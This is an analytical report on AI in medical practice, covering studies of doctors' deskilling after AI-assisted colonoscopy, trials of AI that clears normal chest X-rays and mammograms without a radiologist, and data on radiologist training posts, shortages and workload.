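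One such change was in the patients. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely altered the result, though the adjustment grouped ages only as under 60 and 60 or older. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined.

Workload changed even more. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from waiting lists. Examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the study has no data on how long they took.

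The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had any AI, which also suggests that something else may have changed. The difference could be due to chance, the new patients having fewer adenomas, or the doctors hurrying. Another interpretation, from Budzyń and colleagues, is that using AI makes doctors worse without it, so trials comparing days with and without AI exaggerate its benefits.

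Another objection, from Margondai and colleagues, is that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in the number of adenomas or advanced adenomas per examination. This seems weaker than it sounds, because the number of adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, much like the detection rate, and narrowly missed significance. There were only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, too few to rule out a substantial decline.

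### Lost skill or less careful searching

Even if AI caused the fall, it probably did not do so by depriving the doctors of practice. In the second period they still performed at least 648 colonoscopies without AI, at most 18% fewer than before. They averaged almost 28 years of experience, so it would be surprising if they lost much of their skill in three months.

A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. In an interview with The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". A doctor who has stopped searching carefully might start again after a reminder, but one who can no longer recognise an adenoma would need retraining.

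In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that if AI reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less time watching for them and more time making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They consider this shift harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is off or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials to establish whether the effect is real.

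### Later colonoscopy studies

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of unaided skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more.

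| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after the AI was gone as before they had it. But they had gained well over a year of ordinary experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

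Given the trial's confidence interval, the experienced doctors' final rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so the trial can't rule out a fall of 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also did not count small growths, so a doctor who had started to miss only those would have shown no decline.

Timing may explain why the two studies differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a habit of relying on AI better than a loss of knowledge. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on AI much, since they gained nothing from it.

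In a Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in their examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve or decline over three years for reasons other than AI.

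Given these studies, a large and lasting loss of skill seems unlikely with this kind of AI. A temporary drop in attention is still quite possible, and it would matter to patients examined when the AI was off.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers have tested them in simulators. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of the findings, pilots had more trouble keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more.

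This is bad news for most other professions, because a radiologist or lawyer who takes over from an AI needs the kind of skill that pilots lost more easily. But attention and skill are hard to separate here too, because a pilot whose mind has wandered may struggle to diagnose a failure even if she knows how.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach to a runway by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent flying practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also linked recent flying to manual skill. An airline therefore can't assume that a veteran pilot will fly well by hand just because she once did it often.

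Random selection makes it less likely that only confident pilots took part, but the study didn't assign pilots to different amounts of practice. Those who fly by hand more often may do so because they are good at it, or because their routes give them more chances to. The study is decent evidence that past experience is a poor guide to present skill, but weaker evidence about how much skill an extra hour of practice would restore.

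### Would practice on hard cases be enough?

None of these studies tested AI that takes only the cases it is sure of. In most of them, AI could help with every case or do the whole task. The Polish centres switched their AI on and off by date, so the doctors still saw both easy and difficult cases without it. Cockpit automation comes a little closer because it takes over long routine stretches, but it handles parts of each flight rather than taking some flights entirely.

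The main argument that a gate would preserve skill is that people still do the whole job on every remaining case. In the invented X-ray department, the radiologist still receives 298 of the 300 abnormal films, so she keeps almost all her practice with disease. If the gate hides the AI's estimate, she also sees no marks on the screen that she could learn to wait for.

Shen and Tamkin's trial gives some support to the idea that difficulty helps people learn, because the programmers who had to fix more errors did better on the quiz. But these programmers also did the easy parts of the tasks, so the trial can't show that the easy parts are unnecessary. Singh and colleagues also argue that workers build skill best alongside an AI that mostly works but sometimes fails, though this comes from their model and they did not test it on real workers.

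The opposing argument is that people need easy cases to know what is normal. A radiologist who rarely sees a plainly healthy chest may start to treat slightly unusual films as typical and overlook early disease, or she may come to expect disease and see it in harmless shadows. Because the argument gives no reason to expect one mistake over the other, it is harder to test with a simple count of errors.

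Easy cases may also be better for learning because their answers are clear. A radiologist who reads a doubtful film may never find out whether she was right. Hospitals could reduce this problem by telling her what later tests showed.

The closest evidence about the sense of what is normal is an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Levartovsky and Kopylov cite in another letter about the Polish study. Doctors who used AI during colonoscopy moved their eyes less and more often mistook normal bowel lining for a polyp. But the AI was on during the experiment, so its false alarms could have misled them. Similarly, the Swedish radiologists who flagged many more healthy women when half of the scans showed cancer were reacting to the mix of scans in front of them. These findings show that people's judgement of normal cases can shift, but not that months without easy cases would shift it.

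The argument that skill survives looks stronger when the radiologist is experienced and the gate has low coverage. In the invented department, 420 of the 718 films she reads are still normal, though few are obviously normal. If the gate cleared nearly all normal films, she would have far fewer to compare with diseased ones, and we have no direct evidence about how well she would read films then.

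Designed practice might fill the gap. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. They warn that each profession would have to check whether its exercises cover the range of cases people meet in routine work. The simplest exercise for the X-ray department would be to follow Tomašev and colleagues' suggestion and return some easy films to the radiologist. Reading 20 films a week would take her about 20 minutes, at a minute per film.

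## Radiology trials of AI that clears scans it is confident about

Researchers have tested confidence gates on chest X-rays and mammograms. Some gates clear scans without a radiologist reading them, while others only determine how many radiologists read each scan. Most of the chest X-ray studies ran the AI on X-rays that radiologists had already reported, so they can show which ones a gate would have cleared, but not how it would have changed the radiologists' work.

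### How a chest X-ray gate works

Many AI tools look for disease, so someone has to convert their output into a normality score. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) used a tool that scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100, and subtracted the highest score from 100. A film whose highest score was 7 had a normality score of 93. This score is not a calibrated probability, and it covers only those ten abnormalities, so a film that shows only a broken rib could still score high for normality.

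Researchers usually choose the threshold by looking at sensitivity, the share of abnormal films that the AI flags, and specificity, the share of normal films that it clears. A stricter threshold for clearing films raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The manufacturer's default may not suit this use. Schalekamp and colleagues note that their tool's default was meant for finding disease, not for recognising healthy chests.

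With a fully autonomous gate, the AI issues the final report and no doctor is involved, as the Lithuanian company Oxipit explains in *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* Oxipit makes ChestLink, a gate for chest X-rays. According to MedImaging, a hospital installing ChestLink first runs it on old films to see how many it could clear. Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists then check its reports for a while. Once it works alone, the films it clears no longer appear on the radiologists' worklist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose a British version in which the doctor who ordered the film could still ask a radiologist to look at it.

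Nash and colleagues also point out that there is no agreed definition of "normal". Some studies count only films with no abnormality at all, while others include films with harmless changes. The second definition gives the AI more films it could correctly clear.

### Two Danish studies

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial tool on films from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The radiology news site AuntMinnie identifies the tool as ChestLink. Three chest specialists judged 1,100 of the films abnormal and 429 normal. The AI correctly cleared 120 normal films, or 7.8% of all films. It also cleared 10 abnormal ones, including 1 with a critical finding, so about 1 in 13 of the films it cleared were abnormal.

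The AI flagged 99.1% of the abnormal films, whereas the hospitals' own reports had described only 72.3% of them as abnormal. But the AI also flagged 309 of the 429 normal films, so this does not show that it was better at telling abnormal films from normal ones. In an American study by Nabulsi and colleagues (2021), the AI flagged 98% of the abnormal films in one set and 62% of the normal ones, while radiologists flagged 48% and 4%. The AI and the radiologists told the two kinds of film apart about equally well, each with a d′ of about 1.7. On another set, the AI did better, with a d′ of 2.2 compared with 1.7 for the radiologists.

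A year after the ChestLink study, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) compared thresholds for an Annalise.ai tool in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*. They used films from 1,961 patients and counted films with only harmless changes as unremarkable. Two specialists judged 1,231 films remarkable and 730 unremarkable. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the study's results.

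| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films cleared by mistake | Coverage | Share remarkable among the remaining films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 9% | 69% |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 | 18% | 76% |
| 98.0% | 385 | 25 | 21% | 78% |

Lowering the AI's sensitivity from 99.0% to 98.0% lets it clear 54 more films, but about a quarter of those are remarkable. One showed a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had reported it and sent the patient for a CT scan.

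The researchers set these thresholds using the same films they used to measure the results. At 99.9% sensitivity, the threshold depends on the scores of one or two unusual films, so the same threshold could easily give a different sensitivity at another hospital.

The researchers also compared how serious the mistakes were. They set the AI to miss as many remarkable films as the hospitals' reports had, which was 158. A specialist who did not know which mistakes were the AI's rated 27 of its misses as critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, Plesner suggests that radiologists make fewer critical mistakes because they know why the patient came in. The AI needed a sensitivity of 95.4% to have no more critical misses than the reports, whose sensitivity was 87.2%. A hospital that required only the same overall sensitivity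 from both would therefore accept more critical misses from the AI than from its radiologists.

### A year of silent testing in the UK

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of the Annalise tool at five British hospital sites over 12 months. The trial was silent, meaning the AI analysed the films without affecting anyone's care. The AI classified 12,422 of the 63,083 films (20%) as normal.

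Radiologists' reports disagreed with the AI on about 6% of the films it called normal, or roughly 750 films. Some of these disagreements were not real, because the software that sorted the reports had mislabelled 412 films. Experts reviewed the rest and found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle or overlapping lesions. Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05% of all the films, including the 80% that the AI did not clear. Among the films it called normal, the rate was 0.25%, or 1 in 400. Neither figure includes disease that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

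The AI also left most of the normal films for radiologists. It recognised only 35% of them as normal. About 43% of the films it flagged were normal according to the radiologists' reports.

Storey and colleagues suggest that radiologists could give films the AI calls normal a lower priority, which is more cautious than leaving them unread. But changing the order may not help patients much. In a 2026 British trial described in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis when AI moved suspicious films up the queue and 46 days when it did not. That difference could be due to chance. The median was 177 days when both the AI and the radiologist had called the film normal, compared with 38 when both had called it abnormal. Some of the cancers in the films called normal may not have been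 visible, but the gap suggests how long a false "normal" could delay treatment.

### Coverage outside hospitals

Hospital patients are often ill, so an AI that clears only normal films has few to clear. Its coverage, the share of all films it clears, can be much higher when most of the people being X-rayed are healthy. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies with coverage from 15% to 99.8%. Their average of 42.3% is a poor guide because it gives every set of films equal weight and because the 28% it uses for the ChestLink study is the share of normal films cleared, not of all films.

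The study with 99.8% coverage used about a million films from India. The AI cleared 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal films, or a third, yet only 0.1% of all the films it cleared were abnormal. When disease is rare, an AI can miss much of it and still be right about nearly every film it clears.

The only large study under working conditions took place in Moscow, where AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 screening films and costs fell by 43.7%. Vasilev and colleagues, who work at the centre behind the experiment, report 290 missed films and no false alarms. Their table counts 45% of the films as abnormal, although they put the usual share in screening at 1–20%. They most likely counted a film as abnormal whenever the AI flagged it. The coverage and cost figures may still be sound, but the reported accuracy is not convincing.

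| Gate | Coverage | Missed disease | Time saved | Share abnormal before the gate and among the remaining films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, Denmark | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 abnormal films, 1 of them critical | Not measured | 72%, then 78% |
| Annalise, Denmark, at 99% sensitivity | 18% | 12 of 1,231 remarkable films | Not measured | 63%, then 76% |
| Annalise, UK | 20% | 31 clinically significant misses | None, because the trial was silent | 47%, then 57% |
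| Lunit, Netherlands | 53% | 18 of 225 abnormal films | Not measured | 13%, then 26% |
| Moscow experiment | 55% | 290 films | Not given, but costs fell by 43.7% | Unclear |

Evidence on radiologists' time is scarce. In a Singapore study in the review, the AI's result was ready an average of 819 minutes before the radiologist's approved report. Nearly all of that gap must have been waiting time, because a radiologist can read a chest X-ray in minutes.

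### Where AI may report alone

ChestLink has been certified in Europe for autonomous chest X-ray analysis since 2022. It is a class IIb device, the second-highest risk class for medical devices. The Swedish company Sectra completed its purchase of ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit* page. Oxipit says that ChestLink identifies normal films with 99.9% sensitivity. At that rate, ChestLink would have missed about 1 of the 1,100 abnormal films in the Danish study. It missed 10, and Oxipit's figure is outside the study's margin of error (98.3% to 99.6%). For critical findings, the study measured a sensitivity of 99.8%, very close to Oxipit's figure.

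Certification does not show how many films go unread by radiologists. Oxipit has published an account of Leiden University Medical Centre's adoption of ChestLink, but a hospital can use the product and still have radiologists check its reports. Autonomous reporting may soon increase in breast screening. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that a certificate issued in September 2026 allows Vara's software to report normal mammograms in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist.

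British law does not yet allow AI to report scans on its own. Nash and colleagues explain that radiation rules require a human to sign every report, and that data protection law would probably give patients the right to refuse a fully automated one. Nobody has settled whether the manufacturer or the hospital would be responsible for a missed cancer. But an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report, and AI could give some of those patients a report sooner.

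In the United States, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a more limited product that writes preliminary chest X-ray reports. The breakthrough designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sales.

### The debate over autonomous reading

At the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, two radiologists debated whether AI should read chest X-rays on its own, as Klenske reported in the society's *Daily Bulletin*. Warren Gefter called full autonomy "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future". He argued that AI lacks the reasoning and understanding of context needed to interpret X-rays, especially complex ones. He said it could instead save radiologists time by drafting their reports.

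Saurabh Jha replied that chest X-rays are now so routine that doctors mostly use them to manage known disease or check the position of a tube, which doesn't require a radiologist. He considers it pointless to use AI to save time and then have a radiologist check every film. He also cited studies in which radiologists did worse when they used AI.

In an informal poll reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter. Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, estimates in the same article that 15–20% of AI-written reports contain unsupported statements, such as references to earlier scans that never happened. She adds that an AI cannot take legal responsibility for a missed finding.

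Gefter was arguing against AI that reads every film, and his point about complex cases applies less to AI that clears only the most obviously normal ones. Hong's worry about invented findings also matters less if the AI only has to choose between "normal" and "send to a radiologist". But context can matter even for a normal film. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks clear. Jha's claim that the films are no longer diagnostic seems too strong, since a radiologist spotted the Danish patient's tumour on one.

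Gefter's alternative may save a hospital about as much time as a gate would. Hong cites a trial in which an AI assistant cut the average reading time from 189 to 160 seconds, or about 15%. A gate that clears 20% of films would probably save less than 20% of reading time, since normal films are quick to read.

### Gating the second reader in Sweden

Two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram in breast screening, so skipping one reading can save time without leaving any scan unread. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed a second reading. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

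*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

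The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower with AI. The true effect could range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces these cancers. It did show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

Based on the published rates, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening without it (6.4 versus 5.0), but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. If those figures are roughly right, most of the extra cancers would have gone unnoticed until at least the next screening without AI, and some might never have caused harm.

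An interim analysis found a 44% cut in readings, ecancer reports. Over the whole trial, the number of readings fell from 109,692 to 61,248, according to ScienceBlog. The trial tested the AI's sorting of scans and its marks on suspicious areas together, so the results don't show how much each contributed to finding cancer. Gommers told ScienceBlog that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

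A software update can change which scans go to a single radiologist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave that score to 93.5%. Fewer cancers would depend on a single radiologist with the newer version, but MASAI did not test that version.

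### Letting AI clear mammograms in Spain

In Córdoba, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested letting AI clear some mammograms without a radiologist. Their trial, AITIC, included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI declared low-risk scans normal and two radiologists read the rest with its help, which reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. The number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the share of women called back for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

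Clearing a scan can't reveal a cancer, so the extra cancers must have come from how radiologists read the remaining scans. Radiologists might have found as many or more if AI had helped them read every scan instead of clearing some. Clearing scans only saved time, and any cancers in the cleared scans were missed.

Every scan in the trial also had a standard double reading, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. This protected the women and allowed a direct comparison of the two methods. But because every woman had both, the trial can't show whether relying on the AI method alone would lead to more cancers being diagnosed between screenings.

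Cancer was much more common in the scans left to radiologists, who found it in about 2% of them, compared with 0.6% under standard screening. They also called back about 15% of the women whose scans they read. Radiologists tend to flag more healthy women when cancer is common, which may explain part of the increase in callbacks.

The German screening programme gives an idea of how many cancers AI would miss if it cleared scans alone. Its AI tagged 56.7% of scans as normal, but radiologists still read them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the radiologists who saw the tags called back 1,905 women from 154,891 tagged scans and found 20 cancers. Without those readings, the programme would have missed the 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women an unnecessary callback. In the same group, radiologists found 204 cancers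 after alerts prompted them to reconsider scans they had cleared.

The true number of missed cancers may be higher than 20, because radiologists may look less carefully at a scan tagged as normal. Among scans that the AI tagged or would have tagged as normal, radiologists who worked without the tags found 23 cancers per 100,000, while those who saw the tags found 13. This is only weak evidence that the tags made radiologists less careful, because the numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned.

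| | MASAI, Sweden | AITIC, Spain | German programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0%, because a person reads every scan | About 64% | 0%, but 56.7% tagged as normal |
| Missed disease | 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women | Effect on cancers between screenings unknown | At least 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans |
| Work saved | 44% fewer readings | 63.6% | Some, if radiologists read tagged scans faster |
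| Remaining cases | All scans, with a second reading for the highest scores | Cancer found in about 2% | All scans |

### Practice and audits after the gate

None of these trials was designed to measure readers' later skill. Nash and colleagues share the worry that radiologists and trainees will see too few normal films, but a gate can leave them many. In the British silent trial, about 21,800 of the 33,500 normal films would still have gone to a radiologist. Even in Spain, about 98% of the remaining scans led to no cancer diagnosis, though radiologists would read only about a third as many scans unless their department took on more screening.

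Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal films back into radiologists' worklists, and having radiologists report a random sample of cleared films to check on the AI. One sample could provide both practice and a check, but the two require very different numbers of films. A tenth of the films cleared in the British trial would be about 24 a week across all five sites, which would give each radiologist very little extra practice. The sample would contain about 3 clinically significant misses a year. If the AI became twice as likely to miss disease, radiologists would expect to find about 6, and they could easily mistake the increase for chance.

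## What employment records show about radiologists

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). His advice looks bad a decade later, as the United States offers more radiology training posts than ever and many hospitals there and in the UK are short of radiologists. But radiologists still read nearly every scan, so we can learn little from their employment records about what would happen if AI took only the cases it was sure of.

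Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The timing matters a lot to someone choosing a career. Specialist training takes almost six years on average in the UK, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have qualified around 2022, when radiologists were still in demand.

### Training posts, jobs and pay in the United States

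American hospitals offered 1,090 radiology residency posts in 2010 and 1,449 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The table extends that count to 2026, using annual results from AuntMinnie (2026).

| | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts offered | 1,324 | 1,449 | 1,513 |
| Posts filled | 1,323 | 1,423 | 1,473 |
| Posts left empty | 1 | 26 | 40 |

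Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that the number of radiology applicants fell in 2026, though 1,741 people still applied for the 1,083 posts in the largest category. Some medical students may be worried about AI, but the decline alone doesn't show why they chose other specialties.

The number of radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology. About half of employers' searches for a radiologist in 2023 failed to fill the position, Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports. Average income reached $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that decade, so the real increase was about 10%.

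*Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, a study by the American College of Radiology's Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, projects that the number of radiologists will grow from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055 if the number of training posts stays the same, or to 52,591 if it grows. If radiologists keep leaving the profession at the rate seen since the pandemic, the College expects the workforce to grow by 20.9%. It expects the number of scans to grow by between 17% for MRI and 25% for CT, so today's shortage would persist but not get much worse.

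Some radiologists doubt that anyone can forecast their labour market 30 years ahead, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*. Their doubt is reasonable, because the share of radiologists leaving each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. We also can't work out from population, ageing and departures how many scans one radiologist will be able to handle in 2055.

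### The shortage in the UK

The UK needs 2,313 more full-time consultant radiologists, a shortfall of 32%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Every radiology department in the National Health Service (NHS) responded to the census. The number of consultants grew by 4.3% in a year, but the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 9% in England. About 11 doctors now apply for each first-year training post, up from 4 in 2013.

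The College bases the shortfall on its estimate of how many radiologists safe care requires, not on the number of jobs on offer. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, twice as many as in 2024. The College, which campaigns for more posts, blames severe financial constraints. Of the doctors who finished training in 2024, 70% had become consultants within a year. A newly trained radiologist can therefore struggle to find a job during a shortage, even if AI has no effect on hiring.

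Hospitals pay for much of the missing work through outside companies, overtime and temporary staff, on which they spent £362 million in 2025, enough for about 3,000 consultant salaries. More than a million scans still missed the 28-day reporting target in 2024/25.

Some reports of a shortage are about technologists, who take the scans, and not radiologists, who interpret them. Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrast Hinton's forecast with a shortage of about 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. That shortage is not evidence against his forecast, which was about reading images. If AI made reading cheaper, hospitals might order more scans and need more technologists to take them.

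### Why demand for radiologists has held up

The simplest explanation is that doctors order more scans. People aged 65 and over account for 30% of US imaging, so an ageing population needs more of it. Doctors also scan more of the patients they see. English emergency departments ordered twice as many CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, while visits per head stayed about the same. Eric Christensen of the Neiman Institute told Issue Number One that a scan can be a shortcut for an emergency doctor who has no time for a full examination. Fear of being sued gives doctors another reason to order one.

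Faster reading can increase the number of scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT, Works in Progress reports. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008. Scanners also got faster in those years, so faster reading probably caused only part of the increase. Faster reading can't explain much of today's growth, because AI has saved radiologists so little time. The switch to digital images is more useful as evidence of what might happen if AI saved them a lot of time.

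Radiologists also do much besides reading scans. Estimates of how much of their time they spend reading vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The share was 36% in a study of three hospitals, while British consultants spend 48% of their time reporting scans. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) uses 67%, which includes performing procedures. If the British figure is right, an AI that halved reading time would cut a consultant's total work by 24%. This helps explain why better image analysis doesn't eliminate the job, but not why hospitals want more radiologists than before.

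Many AI tools have been too narrow to replace a radiologist's reading. Works in Progress describes models that each look for one condition in one type of image. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. About 60% of models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of US scans. This limitation may not last, since some newer products detect many conditions and draft whole reports.

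The legal obstacles would remain even if the models improved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a doctor to read the scan when a tool only assists or sorts cases. To win approval for an autonomous tool, a company must show that the tool will reject images outside its competence, which is a form of the reject option. Some malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, and one calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let AI report on scans without a doctor might have to pay for the AI's mistakes without insurance.

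Payment rules can also favour AI that adds to a radiologist's work. From 2001, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid radiologists $7 more for a screening mammogram if they used an early kind of detection software. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

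Demand for radiologists seems to have risen mainly because the number of scans has grown. AI has done little to offset this increase, partly because of weak tools, liability and payment rules. Those obstacles could fade much faster than the population ages, so demand may not stay strong for another decade.

### How much growth would offset a saving in time

If AI saves a share s of the radiologist's time per scan, the number of scans must grow by a fraction s ÷ (1 − s) for total hours to stay the same.

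Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, estimates that AI could reduce the hours radiologists work by 33% within five years if the number of scans stayed the same. His range is 14% to 49%. The table shows how much the number of scans would have to grow to offset each reduction.

| Saving in radiologists' hours | Growth in scans needed over five years | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 16% | 3.1% |
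| 33% | 49% | 8.3% |
| 49% | 96% | 14.4% |

Langlotz considers job losses unlikely because he expects growth in imaging to more than offset the time saved. His figures make this less certain. He reports that the number of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, nearly doubled in a decade, which is about 7% a year or 41% in five years. If all imaging work grew that fast, a 33% saving would still reduce total hours by about 5%.

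A fall in hours would not necessarily put anyone out of work where there is already a shortage. Suppose the UK needs 100 radiologists and has 68, in line with the College's estimate. The number of complex scans has grown by an average of 5.9% a year, and five more years of that growth would raise the need to 133. Langlotz's central saving would bring it down to 89. If the workforce kept growing at its recent 3.9% a year, it would reach 82, which is still too few. With the 49% saving, the need would fall to 68, and the UK would have 14 more radiologists than it needed.

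Langlotz based many of his inputs on his own judgement, because no reliable measurements existed. He assumes that AI will clear 40% of X-rays and half of mammograms without human review, and that it will cut the remaining reading time by 20% by drafting reports. For X-rays, those two changes alone would leave 48% of the original reading time (0.6 × 0.8).

Langlotz's projected savings from clearing scans look too high for hospitals. In the hospital trials of chest X-ray gates, coverage was between 8.5% and 20% at the thresholds researchers favoured. Langlotz also assumes that clearing 40% of X-rays saves 40% of the time spent on them, although normal films are usually quicker to read. He acknowledges that his projection is probably at the upper end, since many hospitals will adopt these tools slowly or not at all.

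### Whether AI has saved radiologists time

Three-quarters of British radiology departments now use AI, most often to help interpret images. Of the departments that use it for interpretation, 13% told the Royal College that it had reduced their workload and 15% that it had increased it. Most of the others noticed no change. A larger share of those using AI to draft reports, 24%, reported less work, but only 11% of departments use it for that. These figures are department heads' impressions. Some of the tools were new and might become more useful as staff get used to them.

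An AI that finds possible abnormalities can slow a radiologist down because she has to check each one. Langlotz makes this point in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that he has to make more decisions every day because of AI.

*Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time found that AI saved time, but the reviewers found no significant effect when they pooled comparable studies. More than half of the 48 studies had declared or possible conflicts of interest.

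Parikh and Lexa also found two large Chinese studies with conflicting results on AI use and burnout. One surveyed 6,726 radiologists and found burnout in 40.9% of those who used AI and 38.6% of those who didn't, with more burnout among heavier users. In the other, radiologists who had used AI for longer had less burnout. Neither study can show cause and effect. Overworked departments may be quicker to adopt AI, for example, and radiologists who dislike it may stop using it.

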